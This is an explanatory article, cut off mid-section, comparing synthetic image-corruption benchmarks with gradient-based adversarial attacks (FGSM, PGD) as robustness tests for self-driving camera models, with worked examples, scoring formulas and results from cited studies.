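# Image corruptions and gradient-based adversarial attacks as tests of driving cameras and other safety-relevant vision models

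## What are the two kinds of test, and what is each trying to find out?

Robustness tests measure how well a vision model keeps working when its input images change in ways that should not alter the right answer. The two main kinds are corruption tests and adversarial attacks. A corruption test degrades the images in a fixed way, such as by adding noise, blur or fog, regardless of which model is being tested. An adversarial attack searches for a change that makes one particular model fail, usually by following the model's gradients, which measure how its error responds to changes in each pixel. Researchers apply both to the camera systems of self-driving cars, where a wrong output can cause a collision.

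Suppose a car's front camera records a street with a van ahead in the same lane and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. A tester makes two altered copies of the frame. In the first, software adds synthetic fog that visibly fades the van into grey. In the second, an optimiser with access to the driving model's weights chooses whether to raise or lower each pixel value, by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This second copy looks the same as the original. The tester feeds both copies to the model and compares the paths it plans with the one it planned from the clean frame.

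*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) added fog to 1,996 recorded driving scenarios and tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that takes images and text and produces a planned path with a written explanation. The average distance between the planned path and the recorded one rose from 2.00 metres on clean images to 2.09 metres in fog dense enough to cut visibility to about 100 metres. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked four planners by changing each pixel value in the front camera image by up to 8 steps. Under attack, between 25.8% and 50.7% of scenarios ended in an at-fault collision, depending on the planner, and each attack took one or two seconds to compute. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly because the models and scoring rules differ. Still, the results fit a common pattern in which conspicuous changes do modest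 damage on average while changes too faint to notice do a great deal.

### From pixels to a label, a box or a path

An image reaches the model as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights. The output depends on the task. A classifier produces one score per category, and the category with the highest score becomes the label, such as "stop sign". An object detector produces boxes, each with a category and a confidence. A segmentation model labels every pixel as road, pavement, person and so on.

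Many driving models output an action. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems whose inputs may include camera images, the car's own motion and a route command, and whose outputs may be steering and throttle values or a list of future positions called waypoints. In the planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked, an encoder turns the camera images into a top-down map of features. The planner has a fixed set of candidate paths, up to 16,384 of them. A learned component uses the map to score each candidate, and the highest-scoring path becomes the plan, with no separate geometric safety check afterwards. When two candidates have nearly equal scores, a small shift in the features can make the planner choose an unsafe path instead of a safe one.

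Alpamayo has a different design, described in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). A vision encoder converts the image into a form that a language model can process alongside text. The language model generates a chain of reasoning, and an action decoder then generates the actions that make up the path.

A vision model is safety-relevant when its output is used in a decision that can injure someone. The term describes how a model is used, because the same network may sort holiday photographs on a phone, where errors are harmless, and detect pedestrians in a car. Driving is the main case in this literature, though medical imaging and robotics raise the same concern.

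### Loss, gradients and access

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right category. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. For a planner, the loss might be the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise it.

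The gradient shows the attacker which way to adjust each pixel value. Its entry for a value gives how much the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. An attacker could estimate these entries by changing one value at a time and rerunning the model, but even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes every entry in a single backward pass through the network.

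That pass requires the weights, so researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Here, white-box access means only knowing the weights and how they fit together, which is enough to compute gradients. NIST concedes that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but justifies it as a way to test a system against worst-case adversaries. A manufacturer testing its own model naturally has white-box access, since it already holds the weights.

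A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs, and may not be able to do even that. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Without the weights, an attacker can still estimate gradients from repeated queries, or compute the image change on a substitute model and try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack.

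A corruption test needs far less access to the model than a gradient-based attack does. The tester only has to run the model on altered images and check its outputs, and can use the same foggy images for every model.

### An average and a worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the two goals next to each other and named them average-case and worst-case performance. Write f for the model, x for an image, y for its right answer and D for the distribution from which images come. Let c be a corruption drawn from a collection C. The average-case quantity, stated as an error rate, is

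$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))\neq y\big)\Big]$$

For the worst case, the standard formula comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and δ for the change to the image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

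The expression under "max" limits the change in each pixel value to ε, the perturbation budget. In the street scene, ε was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Both formulas average over images, but they choose the change to each image differently. In the corruption formula, the tester draws a change without looking at the model and records whether the answer was wrong, so a failure in dense fog counts only as much as dense fog does in the collection. In the adversarial formula, only the most damaging permitted change counts, however rare it is. If a model gives the wrong answer for one in a million of the permitted changes to an image, random draws would put its success rate on that image at 99.9999%, but the adversarial formula would count the image as a failure.

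Which figure matters depends on who or what picks the change. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a model stays correct under random changes of limited size. They argue that many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable threshold. That standard is reasonable for sensor noise, which isn't chosen to cause errors, but it gives little assurance against a person who can search for a rare change that makes the model fail.

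The gap between the two figures can be very large, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values, the weights have average size m, and every value moves by ε in whichever direction increases the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel. For an image of 150,528 values, with weights that all have size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen changes raise the total by about 10.5, while random changes of the same size typically shift it by about 0.03. The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of n, here about 388, so it grows with the camera's resolution. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave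 linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

An experiment on handwritten digits had already shown the effect. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes computed for specific models, with a standard deviation about one sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to 0%.

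A model that survives the worst case is guaranteed to survive the average one only when both tests draw on the same set of changes. Usually they do not, so neither result sets a bound on the other. Fog and blur change pixel values by much more than an attack budget permits. Even the mildest noise that Priyadershi and Frtunikj used, with a standard deviation of 10 on the 255-step scale, pushes about two in five pixel values past a limit of 8 steps, yet it had no statistically significant effect on Alpamayo's path error.

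The average is also easier to measure than the maximum. By sampling enough corrupted images, a tester can estimate the average as precisely as they like for the collection of corruptions they chose. Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss would guarantee that no permitted change could fool the model, but that nobody can be sure a given attack has found the most damaging change. A successful attack therefore proves a weakness, but when an attack fails, a better search might still succeed.

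Some benchmarks also use the term "worst-case" for corruption tests. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, defines a model's worst-case performance as its lowest score across a list of corruptions. That list has at most a couple of dozen corruptions, all specified in advance, whereas a gradient-based search can choose any combination of pixel changes within its budget.

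### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Either kind of alteration can be used in two kinds of driving test. In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded images and the tester only records its output. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the model's actions do not affect what comes next, so the method is cheap and repeatable but cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery from them. In a closed-loop test, the model's output controls the vehicle, and the next image depends on where the vehicle went.

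Suppose fog leads a model to plan a path 10 centimetres too far to the right. An open-loop test logs a 10-centimetre error, and the next recorded frame still comes from the middle of the lane. In a closed-loop test, the car drifts, so the next frame shows the street from a slightly unfamiliar position. The next plan may correct the error or add to it. Dauner and colleagues found that open-loop path errors do not predict closed-loop performance. They attributed this to compounding errors, recorded road users who cannot react, and the unfamiliar situations into which a model steers itself. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) builds on their work. Guan and colleagues report that newer open-loop scores that take safety into account track closed-loop results better than plain distance errors, although the ranking of models still sometimes reverses.

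Closed-loop testing also has drawbacks. The images typically come from a simulator and software controls the other road users, and *DriveE2E* (2025) warns that such traffic can be unstable or unrealistic. Neither of the 2026 experiments on fog and faint pixel changes used closed-loop testing. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared planned paths with recorded ones. Bouzidi and colleagues used NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks each planned path against recorded traffic that does not react. A "collision" in their figures therefore means that the planned path would have hit something if all other traffic had moved as recorded.

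### Where the two tests came from

NIST traces attacks on learned classifiers to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to construct such attacks. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. They looked for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong category, and they found one for every sample they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Their optimisation was slow, but a year later Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a method that needed only a single gradient computation, and attacks became a routine laboratory test.

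Corruption testing grew out of scattered experiments with noisy and blurred pictures. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by adding random speckle to images. Hendrycks and Dietterich turned the practice into a shared benchmark in 2019, applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the widely used ImageNet photographs. They took human vision as the standard to match, since snow, blur and pixelation seldom confuse people. They also complained that, because adversarial examples had become such a popular subject, researchers often wrote "robustness" when they meant only resistance to attack.

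## How is a corruption test built and scored?

A corruption test starts with images whose correct labels are known. The tester chooses the types of damage and the strengths of each, then runs software that applies every type at every strength to every image. A stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, so the labels stay the same. The tester can then compare the model's errors on the original images with its errors on the damaged copies.

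Most later benchmarks follow the one by Hendrycks and Dietterich, called ImageNet-C. Its 15 corruption types fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete packets; and impulse noise, the stray coloured dots that bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
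- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severity levels, so every test photograph has 75 damaged versions. Some details vary at random within a level, such as the cloud pattern in each foggy image.

The score depends on which corruption types the test includes and how they are weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant their average-case formula to weight each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world, but their summary score gives frosted glass the same weight as fog. For a car, sensible weights would depend on the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds the system is designed for.

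A list of corruptions may also count one weakness several times. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, checks for this by ranking the models by how strongly each corruption affected them, then comparing the rankings for all 253 pairs of corruptions. Only one pair had almost identical rankings, with a rank correlation above 0.90, and seven more pairs fell between 0.80 and 0.90. Most of the corruptions therefore added information.

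### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Raw error rates are awkward to average, because fog usually hides more of an object than a brightness change does. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors by those of a reference model, the early image classifier AlexNet. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

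$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

The average over all 15 types is the mean corruption error. A value below 100% means fewer errors than the reference model made. Because a model that is better on clean images will often be better on damaged ones too, there is a second measure that subtracts the clean error rate first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

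Suppose a new model and the reference have these error rates in fog:

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 200 |
| Reference | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |

The corruption error is 200/350, or 57%. The new model's whole gain over the reference model comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. Fog raises each model's error above its clean rate by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points, a total of 150, so the relative corruption error is 150/150, or 100%.

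Something similar happened with real models. ResNet-50, a later classifier than AlexNet, had a clean error rate of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7%, with values from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass. On the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness itself seemed to have declined between AlexNet and the ResNet models.

The corruption error is the more useful measure for choosing between models for a foggy road, where total errors matter. The relative figure shows whether fog is a particular problem for a model, but it can make a poor model look good, since a classifier that guesses at random is no less accurate in fog than in clear weather.

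Models that return no usable answer complicate the scoring. If the tester leaves those cases out, a model can improve its average by failing completely on the hardest images. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides a planner's path error on corrupted input by its error on clean input, then raises the result in proportion to the share of invalid outputs. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tests systems that track a camera's position from its video, and reports how often each system returned a track separately from how accurate the track was. An older system, ORB-SLAM2, returned a usable track in only 37 of 63 attempts with simple image corruptions. Two learned systems always returned a track, but under the more elaborate corruptions it was often more than 100 metres off. In a car, a missing track can trigger a fallback to other sensors, but a wrong one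 may go unnoticed.

### Fog from a formula

Some corruptions have a physical model behind them. The standard one for fog, known as Koschmieder's law, gives each pixel's new value I as

$$I=J\,t+A\,(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

J is the pixel's value in clear air, d is the distance in metres from the camera to the object the pixel shows, and β is the density of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with distance because every metre of fog scatters the same fraction of the remaining light. A is the airlight, the daylight that fog droplets scatter towards the camera, and it makes up the rest of the pixel's value.

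At a β of 0.03 per metre, each metre of fog removes about 3% of the light, so t for a car 50 metres away is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. If the car's dark bodywork has a value of 40 in clear air, its pale number plate 140, and the airlight 220, then in the fog the bodywork becomes 180 and the plate 202. Both are lighter, but the difference between them shrinks from 100 to 22, so the car keeps about 22% of its contrast. At 10 metres it would keep 74%, and at 100 metres only 5%, the level at which meteorologists commonly set the limit of visibility.

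The formula requires a distance for every pixel, which ordinary photographs do not supply. Hendrycks and Dietterich drew their fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which generates random cloud-like textures. DriveBench, a driving benchmark discussed below, also blends a layer of random texture over the image (Xie, Kong and colleagues, *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*). Such a layer can fade a pedestrian 10 metres away as much as a van 100 metres away, so it tends to make near objects harder to see than they would be in real fog, and distant objects easier.

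A simulator can supply exact distances. *FogDrive* (2026) contains simulated drives at three calibrated fog densities, with the fog degrading both the camera images and the laser scanner readings. Its documentation still advises users to check any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog. The formula also simplifies fog by assuming even density and a single airlight value, whereas at night a car's headlights illuminate the fog unevenly.

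### Effects added after the camera has finished

Koschmieder's law describes light on its way to the lens, but testers usually apply it, like the other corruptions, to a finished image. By then the camera has set its exposure, reduced noise, sharpened edges, adjusted tones and compressed the file. Real sensor noise goes through this processing and comes out smoothed and blotchy, while noise that software adds later is crisp and independent from pixel to pixel. A real camera at dusk may also lengthen its exposure, which adds motion blur, or amplify the signal, which adds noise, but scaling down the brightness of a daytime frame adds neither.

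For the driving video set *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) recorded compressed 4K video through the windscreen of a car in Michigan, reduced it to 1280 by 720 pixels, blurred faces and number plates, and then added the corruptions with software. Adding the corruptions last makes the experiment easy to repeat, because each damaged clip matches a clean one pixel for pixel. However, the test leaves out how a camera itself would have responded to bad light.

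Video is also difficult to corrupt realistically. If software treats each frame separately, raindrops jump to new places 30 times a second, whereas a real drop on a lens may stay put for several seconds. A model that combines frames might average the flicker away, or the flicker might cause errors that real rain would not. Hendrycks and Dietterich addressed part of this problem with a companion collection, ImageNet-P, which contains short sequences of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before, for instance by tilting the picture or moving the snow. The score is the flip probability, the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the model's answer changes from one frame to the next. In the noise sequences, the noise in successive frames is unrelated, so the score compares each noisy frame with the clean first frame instead. Thomas and colleagues point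 to a later benchmark, Robust-Spring, in which corruptions stay consistent over time, with distance, and between the two views of a stereo camera.

Most benchmarks also apply one corruption at a time. Aher notes that on the road, rain often comes with water on the lens, and low light with motion blur. A tester can layer several effects, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 12 types at five levels each, there are 1,650 ways to layer just two types.

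### Severity levels and what they measure

The five levels are settings in the software and don't measure difficulty. Designers usually choose them so that each level looks worse than the last. In DRIVE-C, the settings run from 0.08 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corruption is barely visible at level 1 and badly obscures the scene at level 5. DRIVE-C applies 12 corruptions at all five levels to each of ten clean clips, which are about 4.3 seconds long, making 600 corrupted clips.

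Aher gave each clip a "health" score between 0 and 1 and tested whether a baseline neural network could predict it from the images. The correlation between predicted and assigned scores was 0.34 overall. The network did best with underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73). It largely failed to rank the severity of four types:

| Corruption | Correlation with assigned health | Predicted health at level 1 | Predicted health at level 5 |
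|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.29 | 0.372 | 0.259 |
| Defocus blur | 0.12 | 0.380 | 0.325 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.372 | 0.333 |
| Sensor noise | −0.16 | 0.388 | 0.457 |

With sensor noise, the network scored the most damaged clips as healthier than the least damaged ones. It also scored two clean night-time clips lower than many corrupted ones, apparently because it could not distinguish ordinary darkness from a fault.

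We can learn little about driving from these figures. Aher calculated the health scores from the severity setting and a fixed weight for each corruption type, so they automatically fall from level 1 to level 5, whether or not a driving model performs worse on the images. The clips also have no boxes or pixel labels for scoring a detector. A tester could still run a detector on the clean and damaged versions of each clip and count the objects it detects only in the clean one.

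*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides direct evidence that a distortion's visible severity is a poor guide to the harm it does. It tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, with 49 kinds of distortion. Of these, 42 have three levels and seven are on-or-off changes, such as turning the picture upside down, which gives 133 settings. The version presented at the ICML conference covers 15 models from five families, but the detailed figures below come from an earlier version, whose main results cover nine models.

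On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture, mild frosted-glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average. Strong JPEG compression looks much worse, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points for models in the Qwen family and 0.6 points for those in the InternVL family. Frosted-glass blur did less harm to the Qwen models as it got stronger, with losses of 7.0 points at the mild setting, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the strongest. The largest loss, between 26 and 34 points depending on the model, came from enlarging the image by interpolation at the strongest setting. This matters in practice because software often resizes images before a model receives them.

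Saxena and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this, but did not test it by changing the models' design. Most of these models cut an image into small square patches. They suggest that blurring through glass or resizing disturbs the fine structure within and between patches, while compression and brightness changes leave the layout intact.

They also counted how often a model lost less accuracy at a higher level than at a lower one. This happened in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of specialist questions. Those percentages probably overstate the problem, because any reversal counted, however small, and with 869 MMBench questions a single answer shifts accuracy by about 0.1 points. The random seeds fix only the distortions and the selection of questions, and a different selection could reverse many of the small differences. Fixing the seeds therefore doesn't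 rule out sampling variance, although the researchers argue that it does. The result for frosted-glass blur is much harder to explain as chance, because the losses are large and the same reversed order appears in the averages for both the Qwen and InternVL families.

Thomas and colleagues saw a similar reversal in camera tracking. As simulated rain increased from level 1 to level 5, the position error of DROID-SLAM, a learned system, fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres. They think the rain changed which parts of the image the system could use, and so changed the path it estimated, and they do not conclude that heavy rain helps.

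One remedy is to tie the levels to measurements of real weather. *CrowdCC* compared real photographs of rain and snow with clear ones and chose, for each type of weather, two image statistics that distinguished it from clear conditions. Every synthetic level then had to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on the corresponding statistic. This guards against implausibly heavy or faint effects but, as *CrowdCC* acknowledges, does not show that a model that handles synthetic rain well will also handle real rain well.

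### When the score does not fall

A steady score under corruption doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the model may not have been using the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, ICCV 2025) found this problem using DriveBench, a benchmark built from 200 moments in recorded drives. Each moment has views from six cameras, and each view comes in a clean version and 15 corrupted ones. The corruptions include weather and lighting, water or dirt on the lens, camera failures, motion blur and transmission errors. Twelve vision-language models answered questions about what other vehicles were doing, what would happen next and what the car should do.

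Most scores barely changed. On questions about the car's own behaviour, GPT-4o scored 45.4 out of 100 with clean images and 44.3 with corrupted ones. People's scores on the same kind of question fell from 69.5 to 54.1, so the corruptions hid useful information, although Xie and colleagues drew the human test from only 15 of the 200 moments. When the researchers replaced the images with black frames, GPT-4o's score rose to 50.0.

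Multiple-choice questions about the movement of other road users gave the same picture for some models:

| Model | Accuracy with clean images | Accuracy with black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every corruption, which is often correct because most vehicles in driving data are going ahead. In the dataset that supplies DriveBench's scenes, about 79% of the answers about the car's own movement were "going straight", and a model trained on that dataset scored over 90% on questions about other road users when its visual input was removed. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench but kept the common ones more frequent. The wording of a question can also give clues, such as which camera an object appears in and where. The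 drops for LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL show that the problem does not affect every model equally.

One extra run of the test without images shows how much a model's accuracy depends on them. Saxena and colleagues call the difference between accuracy with a clean image and accuracy with none the visual gain, and divide the loss from each corruption by it. They name the result "relative corruption error", although it differs from the measure of that name in ImageNet-C. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models could get much of their score from the text alone. One small Qwen model was slightly more accurate on average with corrupted MMMU-Pro images than with clean ones, so a tester looking only at how far the score fell would have called it robust.

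### Training on the test

A model may also do well because its training images contained the same effects. Developers routinely add noise, blur and colour changes to training images to make models more adaptable. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted ImageNet-C to measure how models handle corruptions they were not trained on, so they discouraged training on its 15 corruptions and asked researchers who did so to disclose it. They allowed training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, but the boundary is hard to draw because uniform noise looks much like the Gaussian noise in the test.

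The distinction matters because training on one effect may not help a model handle another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. A model trained on synthetic rain streaks could therefore score well on a test that generates rain the same way and still fail in a real downpour.

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo et al., 2024) describes the general problem of developers improving a measure of a desired property, such as robustness, at the expense of the property itself or of the system's main task. It reviews 74 papers that measured such properties, 62 of which also tried to improve the measure. Most gave no advice on how developers should use the results. VLM-RobustBench raises the same problem because it recommends training on resized, stretched, flipped and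 blurred images. That may well produce better models, but the benchmark would then no longer show how those models handle unfamiliar distortions. A tester can keep some corruption types secret, or use real bad-weather images as a separate check.

### Do synthetic scores predict performance in real weather?

The most direct evidence on camera images from the road dates from May 2025. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities in ordinary weather. They tested each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then checked whether the models that did well on one also did well on the other:

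| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that synthetic scores predicted real ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship. Scores on synthetic snow predicted scores on real snow well, even though the two don't look much alike. Synthetic fog scores accounted for only about 12% of the variation in real-fog scores. An overlay of frost crystals predicted performance in real fog better than the fog effect did. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

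The overall figure is not enough to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not collect real images. They compared total scores without subtracting performance on clean images, so part of the correlation may only reflect that better models do better everywhere, which is the confusion that the relative corruption error was designed to remove. They also used only one severity level. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports the same pattern, with a strong link overall and for snow and a weak one for fog and brightness. It is not an independent confirmation, however, because Agnihotri and colleagues built their study with the SemSegBench software.

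In August 2026, Thomas and colleagues asked whether a synthetic test would at least lead an engineer to choose the right camera-tracking system. They made 115 corrupted versions of one recorded drive. With simple image effects, the learned tracker DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons. With effects that accounted for distance and scene structure, DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33, so an engineer's choice of tracker would have depended on how the weather was simulated.

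They then compared the trackers on real drives, using synthetic tests that combined a weather effect with a change in contrast:

| Real condition | Synthetic counterpart | Better tracker in the synthetic test | Better tracker on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 18.0 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.4 m |
| Winter morning | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.3 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.2 m |
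| Evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.5 m | DPVO, by 10.9 m |

The synthetic test correctly predicted the better tracker in two of the three conditions. To explain the mismatch on the evening drive, Thomas and colleagues point to effects that a global change of brightness omits, including automatic exposure, headlights, uneven lighting and camera noise. But each real condition was a single drive, and the drives differed in route and traffic as well as weather. On clean recordings, which of the two trackers did better already varied by route, so the two matches and the one mismatch could be due to the roads as much as to the light or rain.

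## How is a gradient-based attack built and scored?

Like a corruption test, a gradient-based attack starts from images with known right answers. The tester chooses a loss, a perturbation budget and a number of steps, then computes a new set of altered images for each model.

### One step in the worst direction

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

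$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε. The attack can discard the sizes because the budget limits each value separately, so changing a pixel that barely matters by the full ε doesn't reduce how far a more important one can move.

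Suppose a tiny model multiplies four pixel values by the weights 2, −1, 1 and −3 and adds up the results. A score above zero means "vehicle" and a score below zero means "clear road". On a scale from 0 to 1, a picture of a vehicle has the pixel values 0.50, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, which give a score of 0.20. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises each pixel that has a negative one. With ε at 0.05, the result is:

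| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

The score falls by 0.35, to −0.15, and the model classifies the road as clear. If a coin toss decided the direction for each pixel, the effects would partly cancel. The typical shift (root mean square) would be 0.05 × √(2² + 1² + 1² + 3²), or about 0.19, and would be as likely to raise the score as to lower it. Only 3 of the 16 possible combinations of directions lower the score enough to change the decision.

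For a linear model like this one, a single step finds the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a large ε, 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the original image. Many deep networks divide the space of possible images into regions and behave linearly within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the attack's direction than along a random one. This is evidence against the linearity assumption in Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, although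 their method still fools many networks.

A long single step can also be inefficient. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used a single-step attack on a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. A budget of 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale roughly halved the classifier's accuracy, but raising the budget to 32 made little further difference.

### Many small steps

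Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π is the projection that keeps the image within the budget. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image.
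3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat from the second step.

The method climbs the loss in spite of its name, because mathematicians describe it as descending on the negative of the loss.

With an ε of 8 and an α of 2, a pixel with an original value of 100 reaches 108 after four steps if its gradient stays positive. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the value can fall again. Bouzidi and colleagues used these settings, with 20 steps, for their attacks on driving planners.

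Kurakin and colleagues used a version that starts from the original image. Mądry and colleagues started from random points and tested a network they had trained to resist attacks. Without an attack, it classified 87.3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. With an ε of 8, accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. All three attacks were run on the same network, so the ten-point drop came entirely from a better search.

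They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses clustered closely, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) still describes PGD as the de facto effective gradient-based attack.

An attacker can also use either method to push the model toward a chosen wrong label, by computing the loss for that label and stepping in the direction that lowers it. Kurakin and colleagues did this because an untargeted attack on ImageNet's 1,000 categories may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. Similarly, mistaking a lorry for a bus may not matter in driving, but mistaking it for open road would.

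### What the scores count

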